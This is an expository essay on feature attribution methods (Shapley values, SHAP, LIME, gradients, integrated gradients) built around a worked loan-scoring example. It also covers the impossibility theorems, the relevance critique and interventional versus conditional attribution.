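# Whether feature attributions explain the model, the decision or the world

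## Feature attributions and the three things they may explain

A feature attribution explains a single output of a predictive model by giving each input a number for its share in that output. Machine-learning researchers developed these methods because the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are often too complicated for even an expert to follow. The methods work on medical predictions, image labels and credit scores. A loan application is a simple example because a reader can check the arithmetic by hand.

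Suppose a lender adds up risk points for each applicant and refuses anyone with 4 or more. High card utilisation, meaning the applicant has used most of their credit card limit, adds 3 points. A short credit history adds 2. Recent credit inquiries, the checks lenders run when someone applies for credit, add 1. An applicant with all three scores 6 and receives a refusal letter.

Each of the three inputs is a *feature*: one column of data that the model reads. Write $x_1$ for card utilisation, $x_2$ for credit history and $x_3$ for inquiries, and let each equal 1 if the mark against the applicant is present and 0 if it is not. The *model* is then the rule

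$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$$

and its output is the *score*. (A real lender's score is usually a finer number, such as an estimated probability of default, that is, of failure to repay.) The *threshold*, here 4, is the score at which the lender's answer switches from accept to refuse, and that answer is the *decision*. Around all of this lies the *decision process*: the gathering of the data, any rules that the lender applies before or after the model, the model itself or several models, the threshold, and whatever an employee does with the file. The model's part ends at the number 6. Something else turns the 6 into a refusal.

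An attribution also needs a *reference* to compare the applicant with, which may be one record or a group of records. "High utilisation contributed 3 points" means that it added 3 points to what the score would otherwise have been, and the reference defines "otherwise". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this need to the way people assign blame, because blaming a cause implicitly involves imagining the case without it. For image recognition they suggest an all-black picture. For the loan, a simple choice is an applicant with none of the three marks, who scores 0, and against that reference the 6 points split into 3, 2 and 1. If a lender instead compared the same applicant, using the same model, with someone whose only mark was a short history, the reference would score 2 and the remaining 4 points would split into 3, 0 and 1, so the short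 history would no longer contribute anything.

### The Shapley value

Anyone can read 3, 2 and 1 off the formula because it is a plain sum. Most models worth explaining are not plain sums, and for them the most common rule is the *Shapley value*, which comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how a group of players might divide what they gain together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. In the loan case, the features are the players and the score is the gain. The features enter one at a time. Each replaces the reference's value with the applicant's and is credited with the resulting change in the score. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders of entry.

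To write this down one needs a *value function* $v$, the rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known. Here $v(S)$ is the score of a made-up record that has the applicant's values for the features in the set $S$ and the reference's zeros for the rest, although that is only one of several ways to fill in the features left out. With utilisation alone, $v = f(1,0,0) = 3$; with utilisation and inquiries, $v = f(1,0,1) = 4$. For a model with $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

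$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^R)\right]$$

where $R$ runs over the $M!$ possible orders and $S_i^R$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $R$. Three features have six orders. In the table, U stands for utilisation, H for history and I for inquiries.

| Order of entry | Score, starting from the reference | Step for U | Step for H | Step for I |
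|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, H, I | 0, 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| U, I, H | 0, 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| H, U, I | 0, 2, 5, 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| H, I, U | 0, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| I, U, H | 0, 1, 4, 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| I, H, U | 0, 1, 3, 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The order of the steps differs from row to row, but each feature contributes the same amount every time, so the averages are 3, 2 and 1. They add up to 6, the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's.

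The averaging starts to matter when features interact. Suppose the lender adds 2 further points whenever high utilisation and recent inquiries occur together, on the theory that someone who has nearly exhausted their cards and is seeking more credit is in trouble. The applicant now scores 8. Utilisation adds 3 points if it enters before the inquiries and 5 if it enters after them, because the later of the two triggers the extra points. Each happens in half of the orders, so utilisation gets 4. The inquiries get 2, the average of 1 and 3, and the history keeps its 2. Utilisation and inquiries split the extra points evenly because of the averaging, since the lender's rule doesn't assign those points to either feature alone.

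Textbooks often give the formula in another form, which runs over sets of features instead of orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. For utilisation, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for history alone, 1/6 for inquiries alone and 1/3 for both. In the lender's original rule, the bracket is 3 for all four sets, and the weights add up to 1.

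A theorem justifies choosing this average over others. Sarpong and Commey list its four conditions. The contributions must add up to the whole gain. Two features that have the same effect in every combination must get the same number. A feature that never changes the output must get zero. When we add two value functions, their attributions must add as well. Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that meets all four. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the result to explaining predictions and gave the name SHAP to a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's output. These methods are now available in widely used software. The theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function and, with it, a reference. Two analysts who choose differently can therefore get different attributions, each the only correct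 answer to the question that analyst posed.

SHAP estimates Shapley values because calculating them exactly soon becomes impractical as features are added. Three features require eight made-up records, one for each subset, while thirty require more than a billion. One remedy is to sample random orders of the features and average each feature's contribution over them.

### LIME, gradient saliency and integrated gradients

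Three other methods come up constantly beside SHAP, and they reach their numbers by different routes.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the case, switches off a random selection of features in each, and runs the model on them. It then fits a weighted sum of the features, usually with a cap on how many it can include, to the model's outputs, giving the copies closest to the original the most weight. The feature weights in the sum are the attribution. For the refused applicant, the fit is exact because the lender's model is already a weighted sum, and LIME returns 3, 2 and 1. If the user allowed only two features, the explanation would omit the inquiries. Lundberg and Lee showed that, with no cap and one particular way of weighting the copies, this regression calculates Shapley values.

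Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes, for the case being explained, when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. This rate is the slope of the output with respect to that feature. In a neural network, a single backward pass, which is also used in training, computes all the slopes at once. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the size of each slope to rank the pixels of an image. The slopes of the lender's formula are 3, 2 and 1. They are the same for an applicant with no marks, because these slopes involve no reference and do not depend on which features the applicant has. Shapley values against the all-zero reference would all be zero for that applicant.

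Integrated gradients, from the same paper by Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from the reference to the case, changing all the features together, and averages each feature's slope along the way. It then multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has travelled, so that the contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

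where $x'$ is the reference and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. In the loan example each feature travels from 0 to 1 and the slopes never vary, so the result is again 3, 2 and 1. The halfway points are odd records, with a card utilisation that is half high and a history that is half short. No such applicant exists, but the formula accepts the values all the same.

Integrated gradients uses the slopes along the whole path because the slope at the end can be zero even for features that raised the score. If the lender caps the score at 5, the applicant's marks still add up to 6, so a tiny change in any feature leaves the output at 5. Gradient saliency therefore gives 0, 0 and 0, although the three marks produced the highest possible score. Integrated gradients accumulates slopes of 3, 2 and 1 until the running total reaches the cap, five sixths of the way along the path,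 and returns 2.5, 1.67 and 0.83. The Shapley value divides the same 5 points into 2.67, 1.67 and 0.67.

The methods agree on 3, 2 and 1 because of how the example is built. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) states that various attribution methods yield the same result for additive models, which sum a separate term for each feature. Additivity is not enough for gradient saliency, whose slope equals the contribution here only because each feature moves by exactly one unit from the reference. The example is useful because it removes disagreement between methods and shows that people can accept the same numbers and still mean different things by them.

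### Three questions for one set of numbers

An engineer at the bank, the applicant, and a debt adviser who wants to keep clients out of trouble might all read the same list, with utilisation at 3, short history at 2 and inquiries at 1.

The engineer wants to know what moved this model's output. For her, the 3 means that replacing the reference's card utilisation with the applicant's raises the score by 3. It does not mean that the lender was wise to add those points. If the lender had added 3 points for a birthday in March, an attribution of 3 to the birthday would be correct, and the engineer would need to know about it.

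The applicant wants to know why the lender refused, and the model is only part of the cause. The lender also set a threshold, which the 3, 2 and 1 leave out. A rule that refuses everyone without proof of income may have rejected the application before the lender considered the score. Or the credit file may have mixed up two people with the same name, and the applicant's true utilisation is low. The engineer's 3 would still be right, because the model did read a 1 in that column, but telling the applicant to pay down their cards would be useless.

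The adviser wants to know what makes people default. For her, the claim is about borrowers rather than the bank, and it is that running cards close to the limit makes someone more likely to miss payments than they would have been with a lower balance. The model can predict well even if that claim is false. People who lose their jobs may rely on their cards and then miss payments, in which case high utilisation is a good warning sign, but paying down the balance with money borrowed from a relative would not help much. Job loss itself gets no attribution because the model has no column for it. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that the results become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state.

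| Question | What the claim is about | What observation would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| What moved this model's output? | The model's arithmetic on this record, against a stated reference and with a stated value function | Someone runs the model on the eight combinations of the applicant's and the reference's values, and utilisation's average step is not 3 |
| Why did the lender refuse this person? | The decision process as it ran on this application | The lender's records show that a rule or a reviewer would have refused the application at a score of 0 as well |
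| What makes people default? | Borrowers, and what happens to them when their circumstances change | A trial lowers card utilisation for a random half of a group of borrowers, and they default as often as the other half |

Different evidence would refute an answer to each question. The engineer can settle hers with access to the model. The applicant needs the lender's files, and quite possibly a conversation with whoever handled the case. Access to the bank is neither necessary nor sufficient to answer the adviser's question. An answer to one question also does not carry over to the others. For example, utilisation may well cause defaults in a country where one lender's model ignores it, and the correct attribution for that model is still zero.

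People who build attribution methods have moved between these readings from early on, often within a page. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) set out to explain the decisions of any classification method, but defined the explanation as the gradient of a class's predicted probability, which is a fact about a score. For classifiers that output only a label, which has no useful gradient, they fitted a second model that outputs a probability and took the gradient of that. Lundberg and Lee list both insight into how to improve the model and understanding of "the process being modeled" among the benefits of interpreting a model's output correctly. The first is the engineer's interest, and the second is much closer to the adviser's.

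LIME is ambiguous because Ribeiro and colleagues let it be set to explain either a probability or a yes-or-no indicator of class membership. In the loan example, LIME may be fitting the score or the refusal, and an applicant who receives only a list of weights cannot tell which. Sundararajan and colleagues come closest to drawing this distinction. They call it clearly desirable for contributions to add up to the change in output when the score is "used in a numeric sense", as in a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features, and they distinguish this from using the score only to pick the top label. A lender who sets an interest rate from the 6 points uses the score numerically, whereas the lender in the example only checks whether it has reached 4.

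*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explicitly separates two aims. An attribution can be true to the model, crediting only the features the model uses, or true to the data, serving someone who wants to learn about a mechanism in the world. The paper's example of the first aim is a bank that owes refused applicants an explanation, because the mechanism to explain there is the particular model the bank uses. This division puts the engineer and the applicant in one category and the adviser in the other, with no separate category for a refusal that came from the threshold, a rule or the person who reviewed the file.

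## Explaining the model's output

Of the engineer, the applicant and the debt adviser, the engineer asks for the least. She wants an account of how the model got from the reference's score to this applicant's, and Shapley values give her one that balances like a ledger, because the contributions add up to the gap between the two scores. If the reference is a group of records, the gap starts from the group's average score:

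$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where $X$ is a random record from the reference group. Anyone with access to the model can check this by adding up, for Shapley values or integrated gradients, allowing for the small error that comes from sampling orders or approximating an integral. But the guarantee covers only the total. A method could meet it by handing the whole gap to whichever feature happens to sit in the first column, so other conditions have to settle the split.

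### Four axioms and the split they force

Four conditions from game theory single out the Shapley value. *Efficiency* requires the features' contributions to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's. It holds because the steps in any one order lead from the reference's score to the applicant's. *Symmetry* requires features with equal effects to get equal numbers, and the *dummy* or null-player axiom requires a feature with no effect to get zero. *Additivity* applies when a score is the sum of others, as when a lender adds a card-behaviour score to a credit-history score. Each feature's contribution to the total must then equal the sum of its contributions to the two scores.

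We can see why these axioms allow only one split by treating the lender's 2 extra points for high utilisation combined with recent inquiries as a separate model. Credit history never affects those points, so it gets zero by the dummy axiom. Utilisation and inquiries are interchangeable, since neither earns anything without the other, so symmetry gives them equal amounts. Efficiency requires the amounts to add up to 2, so utilisation and inquiries each get 1.

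One can break any value function into a sum of all-or-nothing rules like this one, with a rule for each set of features and negative points where features offset each other. Additivity lets the analyst divide each rule's points among its features separately and add the results. The lender's rules give 3 points for utilisation, 2 for history, 1 for inquiries and 2 for utilisation and inquiries together, so the totals are 4 for utilisation, 2 for history and 2 for inquiries, the same as the average over the six orders.

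### Linear models: coefficient times distance

In a linear model the score is a constant plus a coefficient times each feature. No feature's effect depends on any other, so a feature makes the same step in every order, and that step replaces the reference group's average value with the applicant's. Its contribution is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient and $\bar{x}_j$ the group's mean. The formula assumes that the analyst fills in left-out features without regard to the known ones, a choice that matters when features are correlated.

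Suppose that 40 per cent of the lender's reference group have high utilisation, 30 per cent have a short history and 20 per cent have recent inquiries. The group's average score is 2. Our applicant, who has all three, scores 6, and the contributions are 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, which add up to the gap of 4. An applicant without high utilisation gets −1.2 for that feature, because contributions are measured against the group's average, and high utilisation adds 1.2 to that average.

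Even in a linear model, a feature's attribution is not the same as its coefficient. Clearing the utilisation mark would lower the score by 3, but the mark's attribution is 1.8 because four in ten of the comparison group also have it. If the lender scored utilisation as a percentage instead, an applicant at exactly the average percentage would get an attribution of zero, however large the coefficient. Otherwise, a reader who knows the group's mean can recover the coefficient by dividing the attribution by the applicant's distance from the mean. This method doesn't work for nonlinear models.

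### The scale of the output

Many risk models add up their features on a scale that applicants never see. Logistic regression, for example, adds them up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of one half, and log-odds of −4 to about 1.8 per cent. If a model starts at −4, feature A adds 3 and feature B adds 1, then the attributions in log-odds for a case with both features, against a reference with neither, are 3 and 1. Each of the four combinations of A and B also has a probability.

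| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| A only | −1 | 0.269 |
| B only | −3 | 0.047 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.500 |

On the probability scale, A adds 0.251 if it enters first and 0.453 if it enters after B, so its Shapley value is 0.352. B adds 0.029 if it enters first and 0.231 if it enters second, which averages to 0.130. The two values add up to 0.482, the gap between 0.018 and 0.500, so efficiency holds on both scales. But A's value is 2.7 times B's instead of 3 times. Although the features don't interact in log-odds, they interact strongly in probability because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is nearly flat at the low end and steep in the middle.

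With a single reference record, a model that simply adds log-odds ranks its features in the same order in log-odds and in probability. If the model contains interactions, the order can flip. Suppose again that the log-odds start at −4 and that feature C adds 4. Feature A adds 1.5, but only when C is present, and B adds 2, but only when C is absent. For a case with all three features, B contributes more than A in log-odds (1 against 0.75), but A contributes about three times as much as B in probability (0.159 against 0.051). This is because B only has an effect when C is absent, where the probability is close to zero.

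Both rankings are correct. The engineer who wants to trace the model's internal sum should use log-odds, and a colleague who multiplies the probability of default by the size of the loan should use probability. Sarpong and Commey adopt a convention close to the engineer's. For models that choose among several classes, they define the output as the raw class score before the model converts it into a probability. One can also compute an attribution on the accept-or-refuse decision itself, which is another function. Unless the analyst states the scale, the reader can't tell which of these outputs the listed contributions explain.

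### One attribution, several models

Even on a stated scale, different models can have the same correct attribution. Suppose two features, $A_1$ and $A_2$, both equal 1 in the case and 0 in the reference. One model multiplies them, so its score is 1 only if both are present. Another averages them. A third, $A_1 + A_2 - A_1A_2$, scores 1 if at least one is present.

| Model | $A_1$ alone | $A_2$ alone | Both | Shapley values | Score lost by removing $A_1$ |
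|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1 \times A_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| $(A_1 + A_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $A_1 + A_2 - A_1A_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

All three models get attributions of 0.5 for each feature, and integrated gradients gives the same result. But removing $A_1$ eliminates the whole score in the product, half of it in the average and none of it in the third model. In every row, 0.5 is accurate as an average over orders of entry, but it doesn't show how much removing the feature would change the score in this case. Gradient saliency does distinguish the models here. Its slopes for $A_1$ are 1, 0.5 and 0, which match the losses exactly because each formula is linear in $A_1$ when $A_2$ is fixed.

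Some loss of this sort is unavoidable. A model with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible outputs, and an attribution compresses them into ten numbers.

### Saliency maps from randomised networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested how much image attributions, which users view as heat maps over the picture, depend on the model. One test replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The other trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. A map that explains the trained network should change in both tests. Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which weights the network's late internal feature maps by their gradients. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the backward pass, still showed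 much the same outlines of the object, as an edge detector would.

Nie, Zhang and Patel offered an explanation in the same year: guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which has little to do with how the network classifies it. Later work also criticised the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of image tasks had confounded the comparison, and showed on its own simple tasks that some of the verdicts may be artefacts of the tasks. Binder, Weber and colleagues reported in 2023 that uninformative, noise-like maps score well on weight randomisation, and that randomising from the output layer backwards preserves much of the strength of the earlier layers' signals, so even a good map should change only in part. The tests remain useful as a historical warning about guided backpropagation, but they are a poor way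 to rank methods, because passing them shows only that a method's output depends on the model somehow.

### The impossibility theorems

An attribution can depend on the model in every proper way and still not let a reader work out how the model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a large class of methods. In its setting, a user sees the attribution for one case and wants to know whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when one feature moves a little from its present value. The direction matters to someone looking for a change that would help, and whether the output moves at all matters to someone checking if a medical model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

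The theorem has three sets of hypotheses. First, the method must be *complete*, also called efficient, and *linear*, which means that if the model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, which together force the formula of coefficient times distance from the mean. Second, the feature must be able to take a whole interval of values around the case, and some of the reference must lie outside the small neighbourhood in question. Third, the user must be unable to rule out a fairly rich set of models. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, this set must include models that behave that way there and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this because networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero,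 are straight-line pieces joined together.

Under these hypotheses, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the case, the set contains a model with both. An example with one feature illustrates this. Suppose two models estimate risk from card utilisation, with a reference at 10 per cent and an applicant at 50 per cent. Model I gives 0.10 at the reference, 0.35 at 40 per cent utilisation, 0.40 at 50 and 0.45 at 60. Model II also gives 0.10 at the reference, but 0.45 at 40 per cent, 0.40 at 50 and 0.35 at 60. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 for both. If the applicant paid off a small part of her balance, her estimated risk would fall under Model I and rise under Model II, but she cannot tell from the attribution which model is in use.

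Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on statistical tests. Suppose a user tests from the attribution whether the output is falling, and the test correctly flags any falling model at least 80 per cent of the time. Then for some rising models it must raise a false alarm at least 80 per cent of the time, or arbitrarily close to that. Flipping a weighted coin, without looking at the model, achieves the same trade-off. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the paper's conditions, but a user cannot reliably infer the model's local behaviour from their output. Sarpong and Commey summarise the paper differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

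The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. For each data set they trained ten networks, took twenty test cases and moved features by up to a tenth of their range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case, did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on many others. On images, every method was close to guessing. The paper also gives an average-case result for a very simple family of one-variable curves, in which the sign of a complete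 and linear attribution disagrees with the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

The experiments test a way that people do use SHAP, although the mathematics doesn't support it, because an attribution against the average of a data set is not a slope. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that particular eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. A value near zero can also mean that positive and negative effects cancelled.

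The theorem leaves three routes open. If the model is linear, the attribution does reveal its behaviour, as in the lender's original rule. If the question is only about a very small change, the gradient answers it by definition. And anyone who can run the model can simply try the changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for models whose output can't jump, in the sense that it moves by at most $L$ times the change in the feature. To find out whether the output moves by more than $\varepsilon$ when a feature moves by up to $\delta$, they evaluate the model at $n$ random points in that range. The procedure never raises a false alarm, and it catches a sensitive model with probability of at least

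$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a change of 1 per cent in the output and a change of 5 per cent in the feature, the bracket is 0.6, and five evaluations catch over 92 per cent. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, and the paper puts it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. An engineer at the bank can run that many on an ordinary scoring model, but the applicant can't run the model at all.

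Other researchers have changed the attribution itself. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) blame the distant reference, so they let left-out features vary only around the explained case. They then measure how much the variance of the output shrinks as each feature becomes known. Their contributions still obey efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but they add up to a variance instead of a gap between two scores, so the method is not complete in the sense of the theorem. The contributions also don't show direction, so a feature that raises the score can get the same number as one that lowers it equally. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest. It gives an impossibility result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

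### When an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one

The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues make a broader criticism, that SHAP's Shapley values are misleading even when computed exactly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand. The model has two yes-or-no features, so there are four possible records, all equally likely in the reference.

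| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the case to explain) |

As long as feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2. The critics call a feature *relevant* to a case if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values in that case guarantee the output. Here the only such set contains feature 1 alone, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

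The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known. Knowing only that feature 1 equals 1 raises the average to 1, and knowing only that feature 2 equals 1 raises it to 1.25. With both known, the output is 1. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it enters first and subtracts 0.25 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The Shapley values thus assign the entire gap between 0.75 and 1 to the irrelevant feature and none of it to the relevant one. Létoffé and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a continuous function of two real-valued features, so it does not depend on a table with abrupt jumps.

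No outside author appears to have published a direct reply. Mindful Modeler's newsletter essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends such methods in general terms. Its writer calls the refusal to use them "explainability perfectionism" and treats the criticisms mostly as guidance for future research, which doesn't answer a worked counterexample. The obvious reply is that whether a feature is "relevant" and whether it "contributes" are different questions. Huang and Marques-Silva raise this themselves in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They grant that one might see no great problem in two measures that can't be compared, but hold that a feature irrelevant in their sense should get no importance. They support this by proving that a smallest set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. *A Refutation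 of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also appeals to Occam's razor, since if a set of features already guarantees the prediction, there is no reason to prefer a larger set that adds an irrelevant one.

The reply succeeds for the engineer's ledger, because the 0 and the 0.25 correctly account for how the output got from 0.75 to 1. Feature 2 is not a dummy, since changing it moves the output by 2 whenever feature 1 is 0, as it is in half of the reference records. Learning that feature 2 equals 1 therefore raises the average. But the reply doesn't help anyone who reads the list as a ranking of what matters for this case. Changing feature 2 alone does nothing to this output, and moving it requires a change to feature 1, which was given the zero. The dummy axiom gives zero to any feature without an effect, but a feature with an effect can also get zero. Létoffé and colleagues want irrelevant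 features, and no others, to get zero, which Shapley's axioms do not guarantee for individual cases.

Their remedy keeps the Shapley value but changes the value function. A set of features is now worth 1 if fixing it guarantees an output close enough to that of the case being explained, and 0 otherwise. In the counterexample, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0, as the critics wish. The refused applicant has 6 points under the lender's original rule. If "close enough" means within 1 point, utilisation and history together guarantee a score of 5 or 6, and no other pair guarantees a score that close, so those two features get a half each and inquiries get nothing. If the score must be exactly 6, all three features get a third. Both versions lose the proportions of 3 to 2 to 1, and with them the information about points that the engineer wanted. She learns instead which features keep the score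 within a tolerance that somebody had to choose.

Létoffé and colleagues also compared their tool, nuSHAP, with the SHAP software on ten tabular data sets and on images of handwritten digits, giving both tools the same samples. They scored the overlap between the tools' five top-ranked features from 0 to 1, with most weight on the highest ranks. They concluded that there is essentially no correlation, but the average overlap was 0.84 on a small data set of iris flowers, about 0.2 or less on several larger ones, and zero on the digits. They argue that researchers ought to reassess the main conclusions of the many studies that rely on SHAP. The comparison alone doesn't justify that, because the tools estimate Shapley values for different value functions and a low overlap doesn't show which function a given study needed. The studies most at risk are those in which researchers took a small Shapley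 value to mean that the model ignored a feature.

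## Correlated features and the independence assumption

A Shapley value depends on how the analyst fills in the features that are still unknown. If the features are independent, the two most common ways of doing this give the same values. But features in credit data are correlated, because people who run their cards close to the limit also tend to miss payments. In that case the two methods give different values for the same model and applicant, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which values are right.

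### Two ways to leave a feature out

Write $x_S$ for the applicant's values of the features in a set $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the values of all the other features in a random record from the reference group. *Interventional attribution* uses the value function

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

The analyst keeps the applicant's values for the features in $S$, copies the rest from a random reference record, runs the model on the combined record and averages the scores over many such draws. Because the reference record is chosen without regard to the applicant's values, this breaks any correlation between the features in $S$ and the rest.

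*Conditional attribution*, which some papers call observational, uses

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Here the analyst averages the model's scores over only the reference records that share the applicant's values for the features in $S$. The other features then take values typical of people who resemble the applicant in these respects. Both value functions equal the group's average score when no features are known and the applicant's score when all are known, so they divide up the same difference.

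Suppose a lender's data include card utilisation, $x_1$, and missed payments, $x_2$, but its model uses only card utilisation. Both features are standardised, so 0 is the group's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The model's score is $f(x) = 2x_1$. The features are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, so people who are one standard deviation above average on one feature are, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above average on the other. The applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, so she scores 2, compared with an average score of 0.

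| Features known | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Utilisation only | 2 | 2 |
| Missed payments only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ only in the row for missed payments. The interventional rule pairs the applicant's missed payments with a random person's utilisation, which averages 0, so the expected score stays at 0. The conditional rule pairs them with the utilisation of people who have missed as many payments as she has, which averages 0.8. The model doubles utilisation, so the expected score rises to 1.6.

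Interventional attribution therefore gives utilisation 2 and missed payments 0, whichever enters first. Under conditional attribution, utilisation adds 2 if it enters first and 0.4 if it enters second, so it gets 1.2. Missed payments add 1.6 if they enter first and nothing if they enter second, so they get 0.8. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) derives the unused feature's share for a linear model. When the used feature averages zero, the share is half the model's coefficient times the average of the used feature among people with the same value of the unused one. Here that is half of 2 × 0.8, or 0.8.

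The conditional attributions depend on the borrowers in the reference group as well as on the model. If the correlation in that group fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the attributions for the same model and applicant would be 1.7 for utilisation and 0.3 for missed payments. An applicant with average utilisation and missed payments one standard deviation above average would score 0, the group average, and interventional attribution would give both features zero. Conditional attribution would give missed payments 0.8 and utilisation −0.8, because the missed payments raise the expected score and the average utilisation brings it back down.

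### The case for giving an unused feature zero

The argument for interventional attribution is that an attribution of a model's output should give zero to any feature the model doesn't use, but conditional attribution can give such a feature a share because it is correlated with a feature the model does use. If both premises hold, conditional attribution misdescribes the model.

Nobody disputes that conditional attribution can give credit to features the model doesn't use, as with the 0.8 for missed payments. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a model that returns the first of two yes-or-no features, in data where the two are always equal. When both are 1, conditional attribution gives each feature an attribution of 1/4. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports the same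 effect in real data on 442 diabetes patients. Its linear model of disease progression used only three of the ten available features, yet conditional attribution gave non-zero values to the other seven.

This doesn't contradict the dummy axiom, because the axiom is about the value function, and the conditional value function rises from 0 to 1.6 when missed payments enter. Missed payments are a dummy for the model but not for the game the analyst built from it. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restate the axiom for the model itself, so that a feature must get zero attribution if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. Interventional attribution meets this stronger axiom.

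Janzing and colleagues use causation to defend the premise that an unused feature *should* get zero. They treat the algorithm as a system whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish an applicant's true utilisation from the number entered in the model's utilisation column. Intervening on the input means entering a different number and leaving the other columns unchanged. The average output after such an intervention is exactly $v_{\text{int}}$, hence the name. The calculation doesn't require knowing whether high utilisation leads to missed payments among real people, because the change takes place inside the computer.

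This is a good defence for the engineer, who wants to know what the model does with its columns, but not everyone who asks for an attribution wants to know that. An auditor who suspects that a lender has found a stand-in for a forbidden feature wants to know what information the score contains, and a column the model doesn't use can help reveal that.

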